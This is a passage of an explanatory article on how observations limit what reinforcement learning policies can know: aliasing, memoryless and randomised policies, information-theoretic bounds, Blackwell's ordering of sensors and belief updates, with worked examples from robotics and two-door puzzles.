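# How observations limit what a reinforcement learning policy can know, and how sensor design shapes its behaviour

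## What does a learning agent observe, and how does that differ from the state of the world?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent receives a signal from its environment and chooses an action. During training it also receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and tool-using language models this way. The signal rarely contains everything that matters. For example, a camera has a limited field of view, a speed reading may be slightly wrong, and a web page may show only a few rows of a much larger database. An agent cannot respond to information it never receives, so the signal limits how well any agent could do. Within that limit, the signal also affects which behaviour the agent learns.

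### A robot arm with one camera

Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube from a table. One camera, either on the arm's wrist or fixed in the room, took colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. The arm also had proprioception, or readings of its own body, which gave the gripper's position, how far it was open, and whether either finger was touching something. A neural network turned the image and the readings into four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close it. Each action moved the arm and possibly the cube, then the camera took a new image and the process repeated.

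The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. Here that includes the position and speed of every joint, the cube's position and weight, the friction between the cube and the fingers, the height of the table and any other objects on it. The observation is the signal the policy receives at one time step, and it may omit or distort parts of the state. The sensors and their processing determine the observation function, which is the rule that turns a state into an observation. Moving the camera from the room to the wrist changes the observation function but not the cube, the table or the physics.

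The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation. Other policies use the history, which is the sequence of observations and actions so far in an episode (one full run of the task). A belief state is a probability distribution over states, given the history. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe an office robot that might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth.

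Language-model agents fit the same description. When an agent books a flight, the state includes the airline's seat inventory, the observation is the text of the current page, and an action is a click or a typed query. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes training such agents from the older practice of tuning a chatbot on single replies, which it models as a one-step decision problem with nothing hidden. These agents also have limited memory. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), the model receives the task description, a fixed number of its most recent observations and actions, and the current observation, so it no longer sees anything older.

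### The same loop in symbols

The standard model of a decision problem with nothing hidden is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Hsu and colleagues write as six items, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma, \mu)$. The standard model for an agent that receives observations but does not see the state itself is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds two more items, $\Omega$ and $O$.

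| Symbol | Meaning | In a grasping task |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | the set of states | every arrangement of arm, cube and table, with speeds |
| $\mathcal{A}$ | the set of actions | the gripper movements the policy can command |
| $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ | how arm and cube respond to a command |
| $R(s, a)$ | the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ | for example, 1 for lifting the cube and 0 otherwise |
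| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 | how much a later success counts |
| $\mu$ | the distribution of starting states | where the cube and gripper begin |
| $\Omega$ | the set of observations | every image and set of readings the sensors could deliver |
| $O$ | the observation function | the camera, its mounting and the image processing |

In both MDPs and POMDPs, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property. A list of variables counts as a state if also knowing the past would not improve any prediction of what comes next. An MDP also assumes that the agent has what Kaelbling and colleagues call "complete and perfect perceptual abilities", so it is a POMDP in which the observation equals the state.

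The observation function $O$ can produce different observations from the same state. A corridor sometimes looks like a corner to the office robot, so Kaelbling and colleagues let $O$ assign a probability to each possible observation. Hsu and colleagues use a simpler version with one observation per state. They write the acting system as $\pi \circ O$, the policy $\pi$ applied to the output of $O$. The camera and network together map states to actions, so changing either one changes the behaviour.

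Training tries to maximise the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, each shrunk according to how late it comes:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps contributes $0.99^{15} = 0.86$, and the same reward after 17 steps contributes 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. The discount factor also affects whether an agent should stop to observe, because looking takes time. A robot that stops to read a sign gains information but delays its reward, and whether the information is worth the delay depends partly on $\gamma$.

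### Four ways an observation falls short

An observation can omit a variable altogether. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach a target beyond two upright pillars. The policy received nine numbers: three each for the gripper's position, its velocity and the target's position. None of these depends on the pillars, so the observation omits their thickness and their exact position, which drifts at random by up to 15 millimetres either way. Omitting a variable does no harm if it doesn't affect the right action, as with the pillars' colour. If the variable does affect the right action, two states that require different actions can produce the same observation, which researchers call aliasing.

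Noise makes an agent's observations inexact even when no variable is missing. In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026), a four-rotor drone receives its position error, orientation error, velocity and rotation rate, each with a small amount of random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 for position and velocity and 0.002 for the two rotational readings. The designers added it because a real drone's sensors would also be noisy.

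A reading can also be complete and exact but out of date. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, writes a delay of $\tau$ steps as $o_t = s_{t-\tau}$, so the agent observes the state from $\tau$ steps ago. A drone flying at ten metres per second with a delay of a tenth of a second receives a position one metre behind its current one. Its current state depends partly on the commands the policy has sent since the reading was taken, and the reading does not contain them. Over a wireless network the delay varies, so the age of the reading is also unknown.

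Finally, the observation may contain the variable in a form that is hard to use. The cube's position is three numbers. The camera image in the grasping task is 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 numbers, and the policy has to learn which patterns among them indicate where the cube is. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for an agent that drives a system through as many of its possible states as it can, so that engineers can model the system. The agent needs a record of where the system has already been, but the size of that record grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A separate network therefore compresses the record into a short code before the policy receives it. Engineers train that network beforehand and then freeze it, which makes it part of the observation function. If the code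 drops something the agent needed, the observation omits it.

Omission, noise and delay remove information, so they can lower the best return that any policy could reach. An awkward encoding need not lower that limit, but it makes a good policy harder to find during training. The two problems can look identical to someone who sees only how the agent behaves.

### Where the reward comes from

The code that computes the reward often has access to far more information than the policy does. In *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* (2026), the reward depends on the full state, including the complete geometry of the robot's surroundings, while the policy uses partial and noisy measurements of nearby obstacles. A simulator makes this easy because it stores every variable in memory. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a collection of simulated tasks, separates exact forces,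 contacts and velocities from the robot's internal sensor readings and camera images. Information that is available during training but not to the deployed policy is called privileged information.

The training code for Hao's arm uses the pillars' position and thickness to subtract 0.2 from the reward for every step the gripper spends inside a pillar, but the policy receives neither measurement. It still learns to go round the pillars, because their average position is the same in every episode and 150,000 steps of penalties can build that layout into the network's weights. The policy cannot learn from penalties how far the pillars have drifted in the current episode, because information that changes between episodes has to come from an observation.

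Reward is usually unavailable at deployment. Nobody computes penalties for a robot working in a home, for example, and an ordinary policy does not take reward as an input. For language-model agents, reward is sparse even in training. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes the typical setup as a single reward at the end of the task, with no signal of progress before then.

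### Two ways to train, and the conditions of training

The policy typically starts close to random. It acts, the training code records the observations, actions and rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with a high return become more likely. Murphy sorts the algorithms by what they learn. Policy-based methods adjust the policy directly. Value-based methods learn to estimate the return that will follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Model-based methods first learn to predict the environment, then use the predictions to choose actions. With any of these methods, the agent has to explore, because it can't earn the reward for a good action it never tries.

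Behavioural cloning uses no reward. An expert performs the task, and supervised learning trains the policy to predict the expert's action from the observation. Hsu and colleagues recorded 360 remote-controlled demonstrations of a version of the grasping task on a real robot. They trained one policy with the wrist camera and another with the fixed camera, and each succeeded 85% of the time under the same conditions as the demonstrations. The recordings show only what the expert did. As *Agentic Critical Training* points out, the policy learns that an action is correct in a given context but gets no signal about why the alternatives are worse. Learning by trial and error at least exposes a policy to the results of its mistakes.

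Training conditions are the starting positions, objects, lighting, sensors and anything else that generated the training data. A test can draw new episodes from the same conditions, in which case success means that the policy has not merely memorised particular runs. An out-of-distribution test uses conditions that did not occur in training. Hsu and colleagues changed the table's height and surface texture and put unfamiliar objects on it. In the symbols above, these changes all alter $\mu$, the distribution of starting states. A slippery floor would alter $P$, and a replacement camera would alter $O$. An out-of-distribution test need not be harder than training. For example, a plain white table is out-of-distribution if every table in training had a pattern.

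### Same observations, two strategies

Hao trained one group of policies with a penalty for touching a pillar and another group with an added penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of one. Both groups received the same nine numbers. With pillars of the training radius, 3 centimetres, the groups were hard to tell apart: 92.5% of attempts in the first and 94.3% in the second reached the target without a collision, a difference well within chance over 30 training runs each. Hao then thickened the pillars to a radius of 5.5 centimetres. The first group's success rate fell to 9.5%, and the second's was still 89.4%. The first group had learned to skim past with about 1 centimetre to spare, while the second kept nearly 5. (The second reward also discouraged going over the top of the pillars, but removing the proximity penalty alone was enough to bring the collapse back.)

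A success rate alone does not show what behaviour the observations permit. A policy that receives these nine numbers can steer well clear of the pillars, as the second group did. It cannot widen its detour for thicker pillars, because none of the numbers changes with the pillars' radius, so each policy follows the same path whatever their thickness. Memory would not have helped, because the arm passes straight through the simulated pillars without any effect on its readings.

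Every step carried a penalty, so training with a penalty for contact alone led to the path that only just missed the pillars. Making the contact penalty fifty times larger barely helped. Only two of ten runs produced a policy that succeeded at least half the time with the thickest pillars.

Success at the training radius did not indicate what would still work when conditions changed. The wide berth made the path about 19% longer, and because it is a fixed buffer, thick enough pillars would use it up. Hao also trained policies that received the pillars' positions and the agent's clearance from their surfaces. The group trained with the proximity penalty kept its advantage even with these inputs. The extra inputs made a better strategy possible, but training with the contact penalty still did not reliably find it.

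## Why can a policy not act on what its observations leave out?

If two states produce the same observation, a memoryless policy receives the same input in both, so it takes each action with the same probability in both. Write $\pi(a \mid o)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a$ on observation $o$, and suppose that states $s_1$ and $s_2$ both produce $o$. Then for every action

$$P(a \mid s_1) = \pi(a \mid o) = P(a \mid s_2).$$

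The argument assumes only that the policy is a function of the observation, so it applies to a network with a billion weights as well as to a lookup table. More training can change $\pi(a \mid o)$, but the change applies to both states because they produce the same observation $o$.

With a noisy sensor, the probability of an action in state $s$ is an average over the observations that $s$ might produce, $P(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O(o \mid s)$. If two states have the same observation probabilities, they therefore get the same action probabilities. The same is true of a policy that uses the history, with histories in place of observations, so memory helps only if the histories differ.

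If two states are aliased, meaning that they produce the same observation, and they call for different actions, a memoryless policy must sometimes act wrongly in at least one of them. How much this reduces reward depends on the task.

### Two doors

A prize is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door, and the room looks the same either way. The agent opens one door per try until it finds the prize, and a door with no prize behind it closes again after the try. The prize is worth 1, and each failed try multiplies its value by 0.9.

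If the agent can see where the prize is, it opens the correct door immediately and earns 1. If it can't see the prize but remembers its last try, it opens one door and, if that fails, the other. It earns 1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, an average of 0.95.

A memoryless agent can flip a coin before every try. Call its expected reward $V$. It succeeds with probability 0.5, and otherwise it is back where it started with everything worth 0.9 as much:

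$$V = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9\,V, \qquad V = \frac{0.5}{0.55} = 0.909.$$

A memoryless deterministic agent always opens the same door. In half the episodes it earns 1, and in the other half it keeps opening the wrong door and earns nothing, so it averages 0.50 per episode.

The missing information alone causes only the drop from 1.00 to 0.95. Having no memory causes the drop from 0.95 to 0.909, and not randomising causes the drop from 0.909 to 0.50.

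Choosing a door with a biased coin earns less on average than choosing with a fair one. An agent that opens the left door with probability $p$ earns $p/(0.1 + 0.9p)$ if the prize is on the left and $(1-p)/(1 - 0.9p)$ if it is on the right. At $p = 0.9$ these come to 0.989 and 0.526, an average of 0.758. Raising $p$ increases the first value but lowers the second, and the average peaks at $p = 0.5$.

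If the agent also has a sensor that indicates the correct door 90% of the time, one reading carries 0.53 bits of information about the prize, where one bit is enough to settle an even yes-or-no question. The agent's reward depends both on this accuracy and on whether the sensor repeats its mistakes. The sensor might take one reading and display it for the whole episode, or it might take a new reading, with a new chance of error, before every try.

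| Best policy of each kind | No sensor | One reading, kept | New reading each try |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Memoryless, may randomise | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.989 |
| Memoryless, deterministic | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.989 |

With memory, the agent follows the reading and switches doors if it fails, which gives $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$. A memoryless agent that always follows a kept reading succeeds at once in 90% of episodes and never in the rest. It does better to follow the reading with probability 0.806 and open the other door otherwise, because it then eventually succeeds even when the reading is wrong. This is the best a memoryless policy can do, although ignoring a good sensor about one time in five could look like the result of poor training.

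If the sensor takes a new reading before each try, its random errors vary the agent's choices, so the policy itself doesn't need to be random. An agent that always follows the readings gets $V = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9\,V$, or 0.989. Even a sensor that showed a fresh coin flip before each try, with no information about the prize, would raise the deterministic agent's value from 0.50 to 0.909.

### How bad can a memoryless policy be?

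Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) answered this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with an example that has two states, one observation and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The action that gives $R$ in one state gives $-R$ in the other.

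An agent that sees the state earns $R$ at every step, for a return of $R/(1-\gamma)$. A deterministic memoryless agent repeats one action, so at best it earns $R$ once and then loses $R$ at every later step. Its return is then lower by $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that flips a fair coin averages zero. An agent that alternates the two actions loses $R$ on at most the first step and earns $R$ on every later step, but it must keep track of time, which is a form of memory. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 10 for the agent that sees the state, −8 for the best deterministic memoryless policy, 0 on average for the coin flip and at least 8 for alternation.

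Singh and colleagues concluded that hiding the difference between two states can reduce the reward by an arbitrarily large amount. They also found that the best random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one, but can still be arbitrarily worse than a policy that sees the state. These differences have no limit because $R$ can be made as large as we like. If the rewards have fixed limits, so does the loss, though the example shows that it can still be most of the available reward.

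Randomising helps because a deterministic policy makes the same mistake every time it gets the same observation. If the mistake leaves the observation unchanged, the agent is stuck. In a fully observed problem (an MDP), some deterministic memoryless policy always does as well as any other, so an engineer used to MDPs might never think to look for a random one.

Aliasing also distorts the values that learning algorithms estimate. Singh and colleagues showed that, under a fixed exploration policy, the estimate for an observation in Q-learning (a common value-based method) converges to a blend over the states behind that observation, weighted by how often exploration reached each one. Two training runs in the same environment can therefore produce different values if they explored differently. A related method, TD(0), updates its estimate for an observation using the reward and its estimate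 for the next observation. Suppose two observations both lead, with no reward, to the same third observation, but only one of them reliably leads to the hidden state where a reward of 2 follows. TD(0) gives both the same value, because it updates both using the same zero reward and the same estimate for the third observation.

Finding the best memoryless policy is also hard, even with a complete model of the environment. Littman proved in 1994 that the problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Littman (1996), in *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making*, gives the example of an agent walking home from a store. It may end up in either of two places that both look like woods, and the way home is left from one and right from the other. Any deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average. The best randomized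 memoryless policy goes right with probability $2 - \sqrt{2}$, about 0.59, which is irrational even though all the probabilities in the problem are simple fractions.

*On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) shows that finding the best randomised policy is NP-hard even if the agent observes nothing and must choose only one fixed set of action probabilities. The proof turns a network of nodes and links into a decision problem. The optimal value of that problem gives the size of the largest group of nodes with no links between them, which is known to be hard to find. By contrast, a deterministic agent that observes nothing can only repeat one action, so a computer can easily find its best policy by checking each action in turn.

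The best response to aliasing is sometimes an action that would be wrong in each of the aliased states. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes two states that look alike, where two actions bring a large gain or a large loss depending on the state. A third action brings a moderate loss in both and leads somewhere safe. An agent that could see the state would never need it. The two-door room works the same way if a third door always gives a reward of 0.92 and ends the episode. An agent that sees the prize ignores that door, and so does one with memory, which can expect 0.95 without it. A memoryless agent should take the third door every time, because it can expect only 0.909 from the other two.

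Montúfar and colleagues also proved a limit on how much randomness an optimal memoryless policy needs. The limit depends on the amount of aliasing and not on the reward, so a problem with few ambiguous observations needs only a little randomness.

These are all worst cases, and the losses can be smaller on ordinary problems. In *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) cite a 2023 benchmark by Cohen and Parmentier in which memoryless policies came within 20% of the best possible value on 60% of the problems. Van Zuijlen and Antunes take those results as a reason to doubt that random policies generally beat deterministic ones, and they prefer deterministic policies where safety requires predictable behaviour. Their own policies may use a different rule at each time step, which amounts to giving the agent a clock, an advantage that the policies studied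 by Singh and colleagues lack. In the two-door room, an agent with a clock can reach 0.95 by opening the left door first and the right door second.

### Processing an observation cannot add information

The equality at the start of the section covers states that look exactly alike. Most sensors separate states partially, and information theory extends the argument to them. The mutual information between state $S$ and observation $O$ measures how far the observation reduces uncertainty about the state:

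$$I(S;O) = \sum_{s,o} p(s,o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,o)}{p(s)\,p(o)}.$$

For the 90% sensor, the probability that the prize is on the left and the sensor reads left is 0.45, and the same is true for the right. Each of the two possible errors has probability 0.05. Putting these four probabilities into the formula gives the 0.53 bits above.

The state affects a memoryless policy's action $A$ only through the observation. Once the observation is fixed, any remaining variation in the action is the policy's own randomness and has nothing to do with the state. The data processing inequality follows:

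$$I(S;A) \le I(S;O).$$

To prove it, split the information that $O$ and $A$ jointly carry about $S$ in two ways:

$$I(S;O) + I(S;A \mid O) = I(S;A) + I(S;O \mid A).$$

The term $I(S;A \mid O)$ is the information the action adds about the state once the observation is known, and it equals zero. The term $I(S;O \mid A)$ cannot be negative, so $I(S;A)$ is at most $I(S;O)$.

Every processing step between the sensor and the motors can lose information about the state but never add any, whether it crops an image, compresses it or passes it through a layer of a network. A larger network may extract a cube's position from an image more reliably, but only if the image depends on that position.

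The inequality concerns only what varies from one episode to the next, so it doesn't rule out a policy using fixed facts that training stored in its weights, as with Hao's arm. An agent can also gain information by acting. If it opens the left door in the two-door room and finds nothing, it learns where the prize is. That information is then part of the history, so the agent needs some memory to use it.

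The inequality limits how closely actions can follow the state, but it does not imply that a policy should use all the information it receives. Of the two memoryless agents with the kept reading, the one that always follows the reading earns 0.90, and its first action carries 0.53 bits about the prize. The one that follows the reading 80.6% of the time earns more, 0.949, although its first action carries only 0.18 bits.

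### When is one sensor better than another?

If more information never hurts an agent that uses it well, it is tempting to rank sensors by their bits. That ranking fails. The statistician David Blackwell found the correct condition in the early 1950s. Sensor 1 is at least as good as sensor 2 for every possible task exactly when someone could imitate sensor 2 by taking the output of sensor 1 and scrambling it, without looking at the state. In symbols, there must be a fixed scrambling rule $\kappa$ such that

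$$O_2(o_2 \mid s) = \sum_{o_1} \kappa(o_2 \mid o_1)\, O_1(o_1 \mid s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

If an agent can turn sensor 1's readings into the kind sensor 2 gives by scrambling them, it can then act as the best agent with sensor 2 would, so it can always do at least as well. For example, reversing one in eight of the 90% sensor's readings at random turns it into an 80% sensor. The 90% sensor is therefore at least as good for any task, provided the agent can randomise.

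The converse is the surprising part of Blackwell's theorem. If no scrambling rule turns sensor 1 into sensor 2, then sensor 2 is better for some task. Suppose a bell rings in half of the episodes in which the prize is on the left, and never when it is on the right. Scrambling can't turn the 90% sensor into the bell, because a ring makes the agent certain that the prize is on the left, and a 90% reading never makes it certain. Scrambling can't turn the bell into the 90% sensor either. When the bell is silent, the prize is on the right with probability only two thirds, so the agent never gets a 90% indication that the prize is on the right.

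Which is better depends on the task. In the table below, the agent gets one try, and in the second task it can also leave without opening a door.

| | 90% sensor | Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the prize | 0.53 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Best expected reward: 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Best expected reward: 1 if right, −20 if wrong, 0 for leaving | 0 | 0.25 |

In the second task, a 10% chance of losing 20 is too high, so an agent with the 90% sensor always leaves. An agent with the bell opens the left door when it rings and otherwise leaves, so it earns more on average even though the bell carries fewer bits than the sensor.

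A camera and a touch sensor measure different things, so nobody can produce the readings of one from the other's. Roboticists have built similar orderings, which rank one sensor above another if the first can simulate the second. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) point out in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* that most pairs of sensors are incomparable under such a scheme, so an engineer has to name a task to rank them.

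### A ceiling for a given sensor and task

Majumdar and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Performance Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control and Policy Learning*, derived an upper limit on the reward that any policy can earn with a given sensor on a given task. The limit holds for policies of any size, trained by any method, even if they use the whole history of observations. The paper with Mei is an extended version of this work.

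For a task with a single decision and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit depends on two numbers. One is $R^{\perp}$, the best expected reward for an agent that ignores its sensor and always takes the same action. The other is $I(O;S)$, the information the sensor carries about the state. If $R^{\perp}$ is high, the agent can do well with a poor sensor. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a drone that needs hardly any sensing because the obstacles in its path always leave the same gap.

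To combine the two numbers, treat each expected reward as the chance that a coin lands heads. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different a coin with chance $p$ is from a coin with chance $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The ceiling is the largest $p$ whose divergence from $R^{\perp}$ is no more than the sensor's information:

$$R^{*} \le \max\{\,p \in [0,1] : D(p \,\|\, R^{\perp}) \le I(O;S)\,\}.$$

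Majumdar and Pacelli call the right-hand side the task-relevant information potential of the sensor.

The ceiling follows from comparing how any policy performs on real observations and on fake ones drawn at random without regard to the state. With the fake observations, its expected reward is at most $R^{\perp}$, because its actions do not depend on the state. The reward is computed from the state and the observation, so the data processing inequality limits how much the two expected rewards can differ. If each is treated as a coin's probability of landing heads, the KL divergence between the coins is at most the KL divergence between the joint distributions of state and observation in the two cases. With the best choice of fake observations, this second divergence equals $I(O;S)$. A sensor that provides few bits about the state therefore cannot raise the expected reward far above $R^{\perp}$.

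In the two-door room with a single try, an agent without a sensor wins half the time, so $R^{\perp} = 0.5$. The 90% sensor carries 0.53 bits, and the largest $p$ with $D(p \,\|\, 0.5) \le 0.53$ is 0.90, which is exactly what an agent earns by following the sensor. The bell carries 0.31 bits, which gives a bound of 0.82, but the best achievable reward is 0.75. The bound is loose for the bell because it depends only on the number of bits, not on how they are spread over the readings.

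The result is a version of Fano's inequality, which in its original form limits how accurately anyone can guess a signal sent through a noisy channel. Other researchers had already generalised it from guessing to arbitrary rewards. Majumdar and colleagues show that their version is always at least as tight as an earlier one. For the 90% sensor, the earlier formula gives a ceiling of 1.12, which is uninformative because the reward cannot exceed 1.

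For tasks with several decisions, the method works backwards from the last step. At each step, it adds the best expected reward available without an observation to the upper bound already computed for the remaining steps. It divides this total by the number of steps left, to bring it back between 0 and 1, and then raises it by as much as the information in one observation allows. That information depends on where the agent might be, which depends on its earlier actions, so the method repeats the calculation for every possible sequence of actions.

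The extended paper also replaces the KL divergence with a wider family of measures. Each measure gives a valid upper bound, so one can compute several bounds and keep the lowest.

### How close the ceiling comes

One of the three simulated tasks used to test the bound is the lava problem, in which a robot starts at random in one of four squares in a row, with lava beyond the last square and the goal in the third. Each of five steps gives a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. A robot with no working sensor can go left, then right, then right again, which leads to the goal from every starting square and averages a total reward of 3.425. The algorithm's ceiling for a sensor that carries no information was 3.5, about 2% too high. A robot that always knew its square would average only 4.1, so the error is about a ninth of the most that sensing could add.

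The lava problem is small enough for a computer to find the best possible policy exactly. This took about 20 seconds for each level of sensor noise, while computing the upper bound took about 0.2 seconds. Majumdar and colleagues found that the divergence that gave the lowest upper bound was different for accurate and inaccurate sensors.

In the second task, a robot slides along the ground to stay under a falling ball. The ball is equally likely to drift left or right, so no fixed plan works well. One controller estimates the ball's position from noisy readings and replans at every step. As the noise grew, its reward fell in much the same way as the ceiling did. With a perfect sensor, the controller earned more than the ceiling for a sensor at the reference noise level, which proves that the noisier sensor is worse for this task, whatever software runs on it.

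In the third task, a robot made a single decision. It faced six cylinders at random positions and chose one of ten preset paths, using a depth sensor that measured distance along a few rays. Each ray sometimes missed an obstacle. For this task, the authors estimated the ceiling from 20,000 random layouts, with 95% confidence, and compared it with the performance of a trained neural network.

They then compared a sensor with 5 rays to one with 50. The ceiling for the 5-ray sensor was a 79% chance of avoiding a collision, while the network with 50 rays achieved about 86%. No network using the 5-ray sensor, however large, can match that on this task. This comparison ranks the two sensors, which Blackwell's condition often cannot do, and it requires only a ceiling for one sensor and a working policy for the other.

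The comparison would have been inconclusive if the 50-ray network had scored 75%, because the 5-ray sensor might have been just as good or the ceiling might have been too high. For the same reason, a policy that falls short of its own sensor's ceiling might not improve with more training. In the ball and depth tasks, nobody knows the best achievable reward, so the gap could mean that the bound is too high or that the policy could do better.

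### What the ceiling leaves out

Despite its name, the task-relevant information potential also counts irrelevant information. Suppose the walls of the two-door room are red or blue at random and a sensor reports only their colour. If the state includes the colour, the sensor carries one bit of information about the state. With $R^{\perp} = 0.5$, one bit is enough to raise the ceiling to 1, although the sensor is useless for the task and the true limit for a single try is 0.5. An engineer can avoid this by leaving the colour out of the state. It is much harder to decide what to leave out for a camera image full of textures and shadows, so a camera's ceiling can easily be too high to be informative.

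The bound also requires an accurate model of the sensor, including how often and how it fails. If the real sensor is noisier than modelled, the true limit is lower than the calculated one. The calculation also grows quickly. With nine possible speeds and five steps, the ball-catching robot already had 59,049 possible sequences of actions. Majumdar and colleagues list longer tasks and continuous actions as open problems. They motivate their work with the dispute over whether self-driving cars can rely on cameras alone, as Tesla argues, or need the larger set of sensors that Waymo uses. The method as published cannot settle that dispute, because a drive involves thousands of steering decisions on a continuous scale.

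The ceiling assumes unlimited memory and computation, so a policy with less of either may have a much lower limit, as the memoryless agents in the two-door room do. The ceiling is also an average over one fixed set of conditions, and it is the same for every policy that uses the sensor. Hao's two groups of arm policies had the same inputs, and so the same ceiling at every pillar thickness, but only one group could handle thicker pillars.

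## How far can memory make up for a poor sensor?

An agent with memory can combine observations from different times. In the two-door room, the agent could locate the prize by remembering one failed try, but most tasks reveal the state more gradually and with errors. The most an agent can learn about the current state from its history is its belief state, which is the probability of each possible state given its past observations and actions.

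### Updating a belief

Let $b(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ given the history so far. The agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum is the predicted probability of each state $s'$ after the action. Multiplying it by $O(o \mid s')$ gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

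Suppose a robot is in a corridor with three positions, A, B and C, and a door only at C. The robot is equally likely to be at A or B. It tries to move one position towards C, which works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. Its door sensor then reports a door, which it does 90% of the time at C and 20% of the time elsewhere.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the move | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
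| Prediction after the move | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Probability of a "door" reading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Prediction × probability | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| New belief (divided by the total, 0.48) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

The belief is all an agent needs from its history. By the Markov property, the history matters only for what it indicates about the current state. The belief already contains that. It also gives the probability of each possible next observation, and the update formula turns each of those into the next belief. Beliefs therefore work as the states of an ordinary MDP, with an optimal value that satisfies

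$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V(b'_{a,o}) \Big],$$

where $b'_{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. As in any MDP, some deterministic policy is optimal, so an agent that tracks its belief never needs to randomise. The equation also puts a price on looking. An action that earns nothing can still be the best choice if it leads to beliefs from which the agent can act well.

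A belief over a fixed set of states stays the same size as the history grows. With two actions and two observations, 20 steps allow about a trillion histories. But the formula requires $P$, $O$ and the starting probabilities, and a learned policy usually has none of these. It typically uses a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers and updates them at each step from the newest observation, or a transformer, which reads a fixed window of recent inputs. Either network has to learn to form a useful summary of the history during training.

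### What a history can recover

A single camera image does not show how fast a ball is moving, but two images do. If the ball was at $x_{t-1}$ and is now at $x_t$, its average speed over the interval $\Delta t$ is $(x_t - x_{t-1})/\Delta t$. If noise gives each measured position an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the images are a tenth of a second apart, the error in the speed has a standard deviation of about 14 centimetres per second. Measuring over a longer time reduces this error, but the ball may change speed during that time.

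Recovering position from speed is harder. Adding up speed readings gives the distance travelled but not the starting point, and the errors accumulate. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between simulated walking tasks that hide the speeds and ones that hide the positions. A few past steps are enough to recover missing speeds, but to recover missing positions the agent has to add up its speeds over a longer history.

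Some facts never affect the observations, and no amount of memory can recover them. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be two possible values of something that stays fixed during an episode, and let $h$ be the history. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\Pr(\theta_1 \mid h)}{\Pr(\theta_2 \mid h)} = \frac{\Pr(h \mid \theta_1)}{\Pr(h \mid \theta_2)} \cdot \frac{\Pr(\theta_1)}{\Pr(\theta_2)}.$$

If both values make every history equally likely, the first fraction on the right is always 1 and the odds never change. This was true of the pillars' radius in Hao's experiment, where the arm passed through the pillars. If the pillars had stopped the arm, a policy with memory could have learned something about them from each collision, even without a touch sensor.

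### Crossing a house without seeing it

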